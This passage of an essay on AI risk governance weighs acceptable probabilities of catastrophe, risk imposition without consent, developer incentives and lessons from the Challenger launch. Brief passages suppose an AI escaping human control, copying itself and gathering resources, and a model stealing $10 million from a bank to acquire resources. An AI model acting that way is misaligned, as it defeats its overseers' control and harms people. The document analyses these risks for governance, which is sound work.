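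The result depends on counting deaths. A one-in-a-million yearly chance that everyone dies exposes each person to the same risk that the British rule allowed for someone living near a waste site, so a regulator who cared only about individual risk could accept it. Kent is right that this is too lenient, since most people would think losing everyone far worse than losing five people. But his limit is so strict that hardly any safety argument could meet it. If an argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of catastrophe if it does contain one would have to be below one in a trillion. Kent answers that more research before the experiment could have greatly lowered the bounds, and that society can reconsider the policy if it proves impossible to apply.

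Some people involved with the colliders preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about one in a billion a year. Kent replies that one danger doesn't justify adding another. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

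### Limits for ordinary hazards and for AI

Regulators in many industries limit the risk to any one member of the public to about one in a million a year. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators had apparently copied their limits from other industries or countries rather than setting them independently. Limits for accidents that kill many people at once vary much more. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the highest yearly probability that officials find acceptable ranges from one in a million, for moving dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for tunnels and fixed installations in Switzerland. Scaling these limits down in proportion for 8 billion deaths gives a range of about 1 in 8 trillion to 1 in 800 quadrillion. Kent's figure for people now alive is within that range, so it is less eccentric than it first appears.

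Many regulators set two limits on risk. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until further safety measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Critics say this rule is vague and can discourage innovation.

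People who propose limits for AI disagree even more. Price starts from commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He offers one in 10 million as a "very crude upper bound" on acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity. By his own principle, the limit should be much lower, because a plane crash kills at most a few hundred people.

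The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept far more risk. *Should GPT exist?* defines a person's *Faust parameter* as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. In February 2023, while working on safety at OpenAI, he wrote that his own might be as high as 2%. He very much wants to understand consciousness and what came before the Big Bang, which a superintelligent machine might explain. *Why am I not terrified of AI?* clarifies that the 2% was a limit, not a prediction as some readers had thought. He separately puts the chance that the AI race will be central to human extinction at about 2%, and thinks it at least as likely to be central to saving humanity.

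Curiosity is a weak reason for exposing other people to a 2% risk of death, since many of them value their lives more than an understanding of quantum gravity. The hope that AI might prevent other disasters is a better reason, because everyone would benefit. Yoshua Bengio disagrees with Aaronson and told Fortune (2025) that even a 1% chance of extinction is "not acceptable".

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at MIT asked AI companies to calculate the *Compton constant*, the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. PC Gamer quotes Tegmark as saying, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," and reports that his own calculation came to 90%. He hopes that a common method for calculating the probability would put political pressure on companies. But the Compton constant doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk, so a company could publish a figure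 of 90% and still release the system.

| Source of the limit | Highest acceptable probability | Harm | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| US civil aviation | 1 in a billion | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | Per flight-hour |
| British nuclear industry | 1 in 10,000; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | Death of a member of the public | Per plant, per year |
| Common limit for the public | 1 in a million | Death of one person | Per year |
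| Officials, for large accidents | 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion | 1,000 deaths | Per year |
| Compton, according to Buck | 3 in a million | Destruction of the Earth | For the bomb project |
| CERN group | 1 in 50 million | Destruction of the Earth | Over ten years |
| Kent | Well below 1 in a quadrillion | Death of everyone | Per year |
| Price | 1 in 10 million, at most | Human extinction | Per event, by analogy with a flight |
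| Aaronson | Up to 2% | Existential catastrophe | In total |
| Tegmark | None given | Loss of control over AI | In total |

Spread evenly over 50 years, Aaronson's 2% is about 4 in 10,000 a year for each person alive, which is 400 times the common limit for the public of 1 in a million a year. The superforecasters' estimate of about 0.4% by 2100 is roughly 1 in 20,000 a year, or 50 times that limit. This comparison treats extinction as no worse than the same number of separate deaths and gives no weight to future generations. However, it may overstate how far AI exceeds the limit, because it compares the risk from a whole industry with a limit that regulators often apply to a single site.

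### How small risks add up

Häggström warns against using a figure such as Aaronson's for each new model. If 2% were acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and for every new version of Claude or Gemini as well. Suppose that each release has the same probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, and that the releases are independent of one another. The chance that one release goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that *n* releases all go well is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

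1 − (1 − p)^n

If each release carries an independent 2% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe passes one half at the 35th release. At 0.1% per release, reaching that point takes 693 releases, and at Price's one in 10 million it takes nearly 7 million.

The CERN group seems to have overlooked how risk accumulates over time. It wrote that a risk of at most 1 in 50 million over ten years made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year periods, so at the group's upper bound, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be about 63%.

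The assumption of independence may be wrong for AI. Suppose every developer controls its systems with the same method, and there is a 2% chance that the method fails completely the first time anyone uses it. The first release would carry nearly all the risk, and the total after 35 releases would still be about 2%. If the method instead fails only in systems more capable than any so far, early releases would be safe and later ones would become more dangerous. A regulator who uses the formula therefore needs to ask why each release is risky.

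### Sharing a risk budget

If society will accept only a certain total risk, developers have to share that total. American rocket launch rules are a small precedent. Regulators replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for flying debris, toxic gas and blast with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined. The total hardly changed, but a launch company could now accept slightly more risk from one hazard if it reduced the risk from another.

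A regulator could treat AI developers similarly. If the total risk budget were 2% and the regulator expected 500 major releases across all companies, it could allow each release a risk of about 1 in 25,000. Large training runs and companies' internal use of their models would also have to count towards the budget.

A shared total would also solve a problem that Koessler and colleagues identify. For dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, they think a limit should usually apply to the additional risk from a new model. But if each company compares its model with those it expects from its rivals, the model may seem to add almost no risk, and every company could then justify behaving recklessly because it expects the others to do the same.

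Dividing the budget fairly would be difficult. A first-come, first-served rule would reward companies for racing, while equal shares would give a careless developer as much as a careful one. A company in another country could use up the whole budget without anyone's agreement. Even a small annual budget could add up to a large risk, since 0.1% a year comes to 9.5% over a century.

### When nobody can measure the risk

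The most serious objection to all these limits is that a limit is useless if nobody can tell whether a system is below it. Koessler and colleagues accept this, and want risk thresholds to inform decisions about AI but not determine them, at least until risk estimates become more reliable.

A strict limit could make the estimates worse. If a company may release a model only when its estimated risk is below 1 in 10,000, its staff have a strong incentive to produce an estimate just under that. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors and dividing the estimate among them. For a biological attack, one might judge how much the model helps with acquiring materials and another how much it helps with releasing the weapon, so that no single assessor can easily adjust the final figure. Regulators could also make their own estimates.

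Price replies that safety decisions nearly always depend on rough and disputed probabilities, and that waiting for better ones is also a decision. Describing risks in vague words is dangerous too. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources without human help, and added that more research was necessary. "Probably not" could mean a chance of 40% or of 0.1%. With a numerical limit, OpenAI would have had to say which it meant, and outsiders could have asked for its reasons.

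When a risk is this uncertain, who bears the burden of proof can matter more than where the limit is set. Häggström thinks developers should have to show before deployment that the risk is small. No developer could prove today that it is below one in 10 million, so requiring that proof would amount to a ban. But if the regulator must prove that the risk is above the limit, the limit will almost never stop a deployment. A regulator can avoid both results by using the threshold to trigger scrutiny, which a rough estimate is enough to justify. Koessler and colleagues suggest, for example, that a developer whose estimate exceeds the threshold should have to tell its board or the regulator, or carry out more thorough tests with outside evaluators.

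How precise the estimates need to be also depends on the limit. The plausible range for AI starts at a total risk of 0.4%. Even if 1,000 releases shared that risk equally, each would have a risk of 4 in a million, 40 times Price's limit. Anyone who accepts both the range and his limit can therefore conclude that the risk is too high without settling on an exact figure. Aaronson's 2% limit falls inside the range, so someone who agrees with him needs a much better estimate to tell whether to go on.

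Biologists have limited dangerous research without a numerical estimate of its risk. In the early 1970s, some feared that combining the DNA of different organisms might create a deadly new disease, but they had no theory from which to calculate the risk. In 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments, and they did. The next year, a conference at Asilomar in California allowed most of the research to resume under strict guidelines but ruled out work with highly dangerous organisms and toxic genes. Biologists relaxed many of the rules as evidence of safety accumulated, and Berg later said that they had overestimated the danger. They could enforce the guidelines partly because the US National Institutes of Health made them a condition of its funding. AI companies raise most of their money from private investors, so a government that wanted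 similar limits would probably have to write them into law.

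## Accounting for people who bear the risk without consent

Even a strict limit on risk does not settle whether a company may impose the remaining risk on people who never agreed to it. Philosophers use the term *risk imposition* for exposing others to a chance of harm through one's own actions. Driving does this, and so does releasing an AI model that might escape its developer's control.

### Whether a risk wrongs people who escape harm

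Suppose a man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour. The gun does not fire, and the neighbour never finds out. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, uses this case to separate the wrong of imposing a risk from the wrong of causing harm. The man's enjoyment of the game would not excuse him. A bystander could have used force to stop him, and a court could punish him afterwards. Smith takes these as signs that the man infringed the neighbour's rights, although the neighbour was unharmed.

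Finkelstein goes further in *Is risk a harm?* and argues that exposure to a risk makes a person worse off even if nothing happens. That is hard to accept when the risk leaves no trace in the person's life. But we can condemn the man with the gun even if we reject this claim, because people can wrong someone without making them worse off, for example by secretly reading their diary.

If a risk alone can wrong people, a developer cannot defend a reckless release by pointing out that it harmed no one. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) assumes that whether people may take a risk depends on what they could expect at the time, not on how things turned out, though he grants that there is a lot to be said for the opposite view. On his assumption, a regulator can object to a release before it harms anyone.

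### Why a strict right would stop traffic

If everyone had an absolute right not to be put at risk, nobody could drive or fly, because cars and aircraft sometimes kill bystanders. Even making toast carries a chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. Anyone who believes in a right against risk therefore needs a way to permit driving and making toast while forbidding Russian roulette played on other people.

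One solution is to limit the right to high risks. Smith imagines that the man first picks a gun at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet. The risk to the neighbour falls to 1 in 600,000, yet pulling the trigger for fun is still outrageous.

McCarthy describes a second problem, which matters more for AI. A landowner wants to get rid of a toxic chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour faces a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each face a 1 in a million chance of death. A right that covered only the larger risk would protect the neighbour but not the people downstream, even though using the river would kill one person on average. An AI release spreads its risk over 8 billion people, so a limit on each person's risk could permit thousands of expected deaths.

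McCarthy thinks that people have a right against all risks, but that a large enough good can override it. For example, someone who will die without a drug may take it from an absent neighbour's supply, but then owes the neighbour compensation. The good has to be larger when the harm is worse or more likely. McCarthy adds that people who impose a risk should normally ask for consent first, unless that would be unduly difficult. Smith objects that a right is worth very little if a wish for toast can outweigh it. For AI, McCarthy's view would require a developer to show that the good from a release greatly outweighs the expected harm. The developer would not have to ask everyone at risk, because there are too many people, but it could still put its case to a legislature.

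Smith argues that risk depends on how abnormal the harm would be, as well as on its probability. If a toaster kills a neighbour, something has gone wrong that needs explaining, such as a faulty wire, whereas the revolver can fire without any fault because the bullet happened to be in that chamber. People will disagree about which of these an AI catastrophe would resemble. Those who think developers are releasing systems whose goals they cannot check will compare it to the revolver. Sceptics will compare it to the toaster, because they think a takeover would require many separate failures. Smith's distinction does not settle the dispute, but it suggests that developers should explain what would have to go wrong, not just give a low percentage.

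In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that mining and driving differ from Russian roulette because they have value for society and are a normal part of life. Smith replies that a community could make a deadly lottery into a cherished custom without making it acceptable. Nozick also considered permitting dangerous acts as long as victims receive enough compensation to leave them no worse off. But he saw that people would still live in fear, including many who were never harmed and so never compensated. He therefore allowed a community to prohibit some risky acts, provided that it compensates the people this disadvantages, such as an epileptic who is forbidden to drive.

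The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the premise that people have a right not to be exposed to risk. He thinks others may override this right when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Traffic comes close to meeting this condition, because drivers endanger one another and even people who never drive benefit from ambulances and deliveries.

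AI does much worse on this test. A farmer in Bangladesh poses no comparable danger to the shareholders of an American AI company, and the shareholders receive the profits. She might benefit if AI brings her better medicine, but Hansson's condition applies to each person, so a large total benefit is not enough. She also can do nothing to avoid an AI catastrophe, whereas someone who fears traffic can move somewhere quieter or stay home on icy days. Governments can change traffic rules that turn out to be unfair, but nobody could correct an unfair system after an extinction.

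### Justifying a risk to each person

T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism* is the view that an act is right if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on their own behalf, and the strongest single objection wins, however many people have weaker ones. A doctor who can either save Ann's life or spare any number of people a mild headache must save Ann.

The theory is harder to apply when nobody knows who will suffer. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. The first vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die.

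Someone who judges *ex post*, by the outcome, chooses the first vaccine, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Frick judges *ex ante*, by each child's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. If a healthy life is worth 10 and a life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, the first vaccine is worth 8 to each child and the second is worth 9.99, so the second is in every child's interest. Scanlon originally judged by outcomes, but changed his position and credited Frick.

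Rüger disagrees with Frick and imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one weak and 25 strong. The villain will shoot either at the weak box, killing the person inside, or at the strong ones, disfiguring but not killing the people inside. If the hostages' identities are visible, contractualists have to save the person in the weak box. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has slightly better prospects when the villain shoots at the weak box, so Frick's approach favours that option. Rüger does not see how opaque glass could make that difference.

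The ex ante and ex post approaches diverge more sharply over AI. Suppose that a release has a 1% chance of killing everyone. A healthy 20-year-old who expects to live another 60 years would lose 0.6 years on average. Suppose the release also gives a man with a fatal disease a 10% chance of a cure and another 30 years of life, so that a ban would deprive him of 3 years on average. The sick man has the stronger complaint, and complaints from different people are not added together. Someone who judges ex ante would therefore have to allow the release, even though the expected death toll is 80 million. Someone who judges ex post and refuses to discount unlikely deaths would side with the 20-year-old, but by the same reasoning would have to ban all flights.

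James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes a similar dilemma, in which judging by outcomes makes most public policy hard to justify, while judging by prospects may lead back to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, tries to combine the approaches by counting both the harms that occur and the risks people live under. Scharding (2020) adds that people tolerate different amounts of risk, so some could reasonably reject any given threshold, and suggests using the population's average preference. Scott Aaronson's willingness to accept a 2% risk would then be one answer among billions, though the most cautious people would still face more risk than they accept. Contractualism gives a good reason why a developer owes each person a justification, but it is a poor guide to extinction because it ignores how many people would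 die.

### Why individual consent does not scale

Doctors are expected to explain a risk to patients and ask for their consent before imposing it. After the Nazi experiments on prisoners, the Nuremberg Code called a research subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Informed Consent*). Häggström writes that at first glance it seems immoral for Sam Altman to risk Häggström's life without such consent, but he does not think the medical rule works for large engineering projects. If all 8 billion people had a veto, a single refusal would block any project that affected everyone. Hansson would not count majority approval as informed consent, because people who refused could not opt out.

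The same difficulty arises with geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate, which Wong examined in 2016. A country that dimmed sunlight to cool itself would cool its neighbours too. Häggström considers geoengineering perhaps the closest comparison to superhuman AI, since both could affect almost everyone on the planet.

In 2006, Hansson raised two further objections to extending informed consent in this way. The first is that companies often cannot tell exactly whom a project will affect, though extinction would affect everyone. The second, which is more serious for AI, is that people giving informed consent can only accept or refuse a finished proposal, when they may have wanted a say in what the alternatives were. A vote on a finished model would come after the company had decided what to build, how fast, and with which safeguards.

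### Who could agree on everyone's behalf

Häggström still thinks that companies need the population's collective consent. He says this would take elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters are well informed, and in 2025 he saw neither condition met. Even in such elections, most voters would be choosing between parties on many issues at once. The losing side in an election usually accepts the result partly because it can win the next one. Extinction would take away that chance, so a narrow majority has less authority to accept the risk than to raise a tax. Many constitutions require more than a bare majority for changes that are hard to reverse.

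A law specifically about AI would be better evidence of public agreement than an election. Legislators can question developers, attach conditions to a release and amend the rules when they learn more. But the law is evidence that the public accepts the risk only if legislators addressed that risk openly. If a parliament has never debated the chance of extinction, its failure to ban AI does not show that it accepted that chance on the public's behalf.

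A citizens' assembly could help with the shortage of well-informed voters. In 2016, Ireland brought together 99 randomly chosen citizens to hear evidence on subjects including the country's constitutional ban on abortion. They recommended ending the ban, and voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. An assembly on AI could study how much risk people should accept, and in return for which benefits. It could not consent for everyone, because nobody elected its members, but the wider public could approve its recommendations in a referendum, as happened in Ireland.

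All these methods work within a single country, but the risk extends to people in other countries. Nuclear testing raised the same problem, because wind carried radioactive fallout into countries that had not agreed to the tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere, but France refused to join the treaty. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973. The court never ruled on whether the tests were lawful, because France announced that it would move them underground. A treaty on AI would let governments speak for their own people, although some of those governments are not democratic. Waiting for every country to agree would bring back the veto, because any one country could refuse.

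Nobody can ask future people for their consent. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner for future generations who can advise public bodies and make them explain why they reject the advice, but cannot block their decisions. A similar official could take part in decisions about AI, though they would have to guess what people not yet born would want.

It is also unclear whether contractualists owe future people a justification. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, compares shooting at a visible person with destroying a closed box that may contain someone. In Zameska's view, contractualists should give priority to the person they know exists, because they owe justifications only to actual people. If AI caused extinction, the people who would have lived later would never exist, so on this view they would have no complaint. But if humans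 permanently lost control, later generations would have to live with the result and could object that their ancestors had risked their freedom.

### What polls measure

Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues surveyed 400 registered American voters and 120 AI researchers for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (June 2024). When asked "In your opinion, who should manage risks from advanced AI?", more than half of each group chose a single option covering international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and NGOs. About 26% of voters and 15% of researchers chose technology companies.

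The other policy question was "In your opinion, what should we do about risks from advanced AI?" The answers ranged from pausing development to accelerating it, and voters preferred a slower pace than the researchers did. Both questions mention risks but not benefits, which may have encouraged cautious answers. The researchers who answered may not be typical of their field, since they were only some of the 8,000 whom Gruetzemacher and colleagues had invited. The YouGov survey of October 2025 asked Americans how likely AI was to destroy humanity, so it measured their fear but not whether they consented to the risk.

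Voters also thought AI's dangers were more likely and more damaging than the researchers did. Ignorance might explain the difference, but Hansson (2004) suggests another reason in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. For people who cannot check a technology themselves, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. Similarly, someone who has opened a revolver and found it empty can still sensibly refuse to let anybody point it at their head and pull the trigger, because they may have missed a bullet.

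A poll does not establish consent, even when most respondents favour development. People answer in a few minutes, without seeing the developers' evidence, and they cannot attach conditions or withdraw their agreement later. A respondent who would accept a risk for herself has no authority to accept it for someone who disagrees. Voters in an election overrule others too, but under rules that were in place before anyone knew the result. A poll can still help rebut a company's claim that the public has quietly accepted the risk.

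### Compensation when nobody is left to receive it

Societies tolerate many dangerous activities partly because victims can receive compensation. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, argues that people who judge risks ex ante, by what could be expected beforehand, cannot explain why victims of useful activities deserve compensation. If a risk was in your interest when you faced it, you seem to have no complaint when it goes badly. Compensation faces a more basic problem with AI, because extinction would leave no victims to compensate and no company to pay them. A developer that expects to pay only after a disaster therefore has no financial reason to worry more about extinction than about a disaster that bankrupts it.

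In *The Injustice of Risk Imposition and ex ante Compensation*, Ferretti defends paying everyone in advance for being put at risk. At $13 million per life, a 0.1% risk of death would mean paying each person $13,000, or $104 trillion for 8 billion people, close to a year's output of the world economy. A one-in-a-million risk would mean paying $13 each, or $104 billion in total. These figures apply an American value of life to everyone, but they show how much money those who impose a risk save when they don't have to compensate the people who bear it. Even a generous payment would not amount to consent, since people who would have refused the money would face the same danger.

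The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed using *punitive damages*, which courts award on top of compensation, to make developers pay for catastrophes before they happen. When an AI system causes a harm that could easily have been much worse, the developer would also pay for the larger risk. Suppose a model steals $10 million from a bank while trying to gather resources for itself. Suppose also that releasing the model carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people, whose lives are valued at $13 trillion. The expected loss is $130 million. If one such release in ten leads to a lawsuit over a near miss, punitive damages of $1.3 billion would make the developer's average cost per release equal to the expected loss.

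The proposal gives companies a reason to prevent disasters that no court could deal with afterwards. However, a judge would need to estimate the probability of catastrophe, which experts disagree about. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has discouraged awards of more than nine times the compensation. The award in this example is 130 times the compensation. The money would also go to the bank, although everyone bore the risk. And if the first serious failure killed everyone, there would be no earlier near miss to bring to court.

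### The risks of stopping AI

A ban on AI would also impose risks on people who did not agree to it, including people with incurable diseases and anyone who might die in a pandemic that AI could have prevented. Häggström reports that Aaronson accepts some risk from AI for this kind of reason. If imposing a risk without consent is wrong, a legislature that halts AI may commit the same wrong as a developer that builds it.

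One reply is that the developer creates a new danger, while the legislature leaves an old one in place. Most people think it is worse to poison a river than to fail to clean one. But a ban also stops others from helping, much like closing a laboratory that was close to a cure. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder defends both a right not to face risks without sufficient reason and a right, within limits, to act in ways that put others at risk.

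A legislature's decision to ban AI and a company's decision to release it differ in who makes them and whether anyone can reverse them. Voters can replace the legislature, and the next one can lift the ban, though too late for those who died in the meantime. No one outside a company votes on its releases, and nobody could reverse an extinction that a release caused. Nozick's principle would also require the legislature to compensate people who lose from a ban, perhaps by paying for other medical research.

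Lack of consent cannot settle whether to build advanced AI or ban it, because either choice puts people at risk without their agreement. It is a stronger argument for scrutiny, because the public cannot give informed agreement to either choice while developers keep the evidence to themselves. Scrutiny can still give people grounds for complaint, as when a patient dies while a review delays a cure. A legislator could answer that complaint only if the review could have changed the decision.

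## Deciding how far to trust a developer's own judgement

Examining developers' decisions can do more than delay a release, because even sincere, well-informed people sometimes mistake a dangerous release for a safe one, or the reverse. Several features of AI development make it likely that their mistakes will favour going ahead.

### Why one optimist is enough

Suppose five developers could each take the same dangerous step, such as releasing a certain kind of model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

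Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, everyone wants only the common good, and each person estimates the value of a step with a random error that is as likely to be too low as too high. When any one person can take the step, the highest estimate determines whether it happens, and the highest of five estimates is usually too high. Their historical example is Thomas Austin, who released a couple of dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so and had not. He thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

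The 41% figure depends on the developers' errors being independent. AI developers hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar methods, so they may well make the same mistake at the same time. The table compares independent errors with two other cases. In the middle row, the five developers share a single judgement half the time and judge independently the other half.

| Errors among five developers | At least one wrongly goes ahead | A majority wrongly approves |
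|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 0.9% |
| Shared half the time | 25% | 5% |
| Always shared | 10% | 10% |

Shared errors make it less likely that anyone goes ahead, but they also make agreement less reassuring. If errors are independent, a developer about to make a mistake could usually discover it by asking the other four. If all five rely on the same faulty test, asking the others won't reveal the mistake, and only someone who uses a different method can find it.

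Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People who could each take the step can share their evidence, or hold a vote and accept the result even if they still disagree with it. If they can't communicate, each can demand stronger evidence before acting, and the more people who could act, the stronger it should be. The paper also points out that voters may mostly be people who favoured the project from the start, because those who thought it too dangerous may never have acquired the means to carry it out. A vote among AI developers would have this flaw.

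Unilateral action has also done a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues admit that many advances came from people whose contemporaries would have stopped them, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites that admission to argue against them. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. For AI, a simpler reply is that a society can tolerate many failed experiments for the sake of a few brilliant ones only if it survives them all.

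The same arithmetic is also a reason not to give many people a veto. If five regulators could each block a release, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, at least one would block a safe model 41% of the time. The curse is therefore a reason to make decisions jointly rather than to keep adding people who can each block a release.

### Money, rivals and values

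Real developers have more reasons to go ahead than the people in the model. A company that releases a stronger system gains customers and investors, and it bears only a small part of the loss if something goes terribly wrong. This conflict of interest can distort a decision even if nobody lies. Staff under pressure to launch will look hard for a flaw in a test that gives an alarming result, but they may not look for one when the result is reassuring. Each choice seems reasonable, but together they leave more false reassurances than false alarms uncorrected.

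A developer might argue that if it waits, a less careful competitor will get there first. This sounds responsible and could be true of one company, but every company can say it, and they cannot all be more careful than one another. The people deciding whether it is true also have a great deal to gain from believing it.

Staff may also value the possible outcomes differently from the public. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that many people at AI companies lean towards utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. If AI systems could be far happier than humans, a utilitarian might risk human extinction to create vast numbers of them. The commentary cites Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because they think AI will be morally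 superior, and another 5% because they think it will be fitter to survive.

These estimates come from one man, not a survey. Much of the other evidence is personal ties, including marriages and a shared house, which are weak evidence of how anyone would decide on a release. The writers acknowledge that perhaps none of the people they name endorses extinction. They also want the government to eventually block utilitarian influence inside the companies, which would require officials to judge employees by their philosophy.

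A more modest worry is that developers who don't welcome extinction may still accept risks that other people would reject. Scott Aaronson and Yoshua Bengio, for example, would disagree about whether to go ahead with a release even if they agreed that it carried a 1% risk. A company that calls a risk acceptable is making a value judgement as well as a technical one, and its engineers have no special expertise in value judgements. If the company published the level of risk it accepted and its reasons, other people could challenge that judgement without investigating anybody's beliefs.

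### What testing can miss

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 trials of a model and sees no serious failure. By a standard statistical rule, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If customers start 100 million sessions a day, that rate would still allow about 30,000 failures a day. To rule out, with the same confidence, a failure that happens once in a billion sessions, the developer would need about three billion clean trials.

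Even this weak guarantee holds only if the tests resemble real use. Customers combine a model with tools and data that its testers never tried, and criminals look for the situations that testers missed. Making a test more realistic can also make it more dangerous. A tester who wants to know what a model would do with internet access can either provide real access and accept the danger, or build an imitation and hope that the model would behave the same way on the real internet.

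### The *Challenger* launch

NASA put every space shuttle launch through several levels of review, starting with written certificates from its contractors, but the reviews did not prevent the loss of *Challenger* in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report, the physicist Richard Feynman asked why managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, a thousand times lower than engineers did. He noted that, at the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

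The shuttle programme's record of successful flights could not settle the disagreement. *Challenger* was lost on the programme's 25th flight. Even if the risk was about 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, the chance of 24 successes in a row was 79%.

But the flights had produced warnings. Hot gas had eroded the *O-rings*, the rubber seals between sections of the booster rockets, although the designers had not intended them to erode. On one flight, the erosion reached a third of the depth at which tests showed a ring would fail, and officials called this a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared it to a bridge with a crack one third of the way through a beam. The bridge's design has failed even though the bridge still stands, so the remaining two thirds of the beam is not a safety margin.

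Feynman found that the rules for the main engines had loosened in the same way. NASA at first seems to have limited parts to half the running time that sample engines had survived. It later allowed turbine blades to run for as long as blades had run when inspectors found a crack. Some then argued that a crack did not count as a failure unless the blade broke. Feynman thought the criteria changed because engineers could not meet the original ones and keep to the launch schedule. He thought managers may have given their low estimate of the risk to reassure the government and protect their funding, or they may have sincerely believed it because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

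The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident used testimony to reconstruct the evening before the launch. Engineers at the booster maker Thiokol learned that the temperature would be about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. They recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which the seals had flown. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that cold rubber would close the gap more slowly. NASA officials asked him to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past the seals on a launch at 75°F.

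Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break, which lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing until they realised that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior manager, then asked Bob Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his recommendation. He later testified that the company had always had to prove to NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening it was trying to prove that the motor would fail, and could not.

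The officials who made the final decision never heard about the argument. The NASA manager responsible for shuttle projects at the Marshall centre testified that he had decided not to pass it upwards. The officials also didn't know that the booster project manager had placed a formal constraint on launches because of earlier seal damage, then waived it six times in a row. The commission concluded that the officials would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts.

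A better procedure would have kept the shuttle on the ground until someone showed that the seals would work in the cold. It would have given Boisjoly a way to reach the people making the final decision without going through his own managers. It would have stopped the person who imposed a constraint from waiving it alone, and required each waiver to appear in the papers for the final review. NASA would also have had to decide in advance that any erosion of the seals counted as a failure, so that nobody could reinterpret it as a safety margin.

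None of this would have required exceptional ability or an outside regulator, since NASA already did something similar with the shuttle's software. A separate group took what Feynman called "an adversary attitude" to the programmers and tested the code as a suspicious customer would. The group treated any error found at that stage as serious, and had found only about six. Managers had recently suggested cutting back these tests because they cost so much.

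The Challenger disaster looks more avoidable in hindsight than it did the evening before the launch, when the evidence about temperature was incomplete. Boisjoly himself accepted that managers are entitled to hear an engineer's advice and decide against it. Price adds that NASA at least had an institution with the authority to assess such a warning, whereas in 2023 he could find none for AI.

### What developers did in 2026

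Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with one under which it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. There is a serious argument for the change, since one company's pause may achieve little if its rivals continue. But the new promise lapses when competitors are close, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Outsiders could read the old pledge and see that the company was free to change it, but they could not have known when it would. They still cannot easily check the company's own estimate of its lead.

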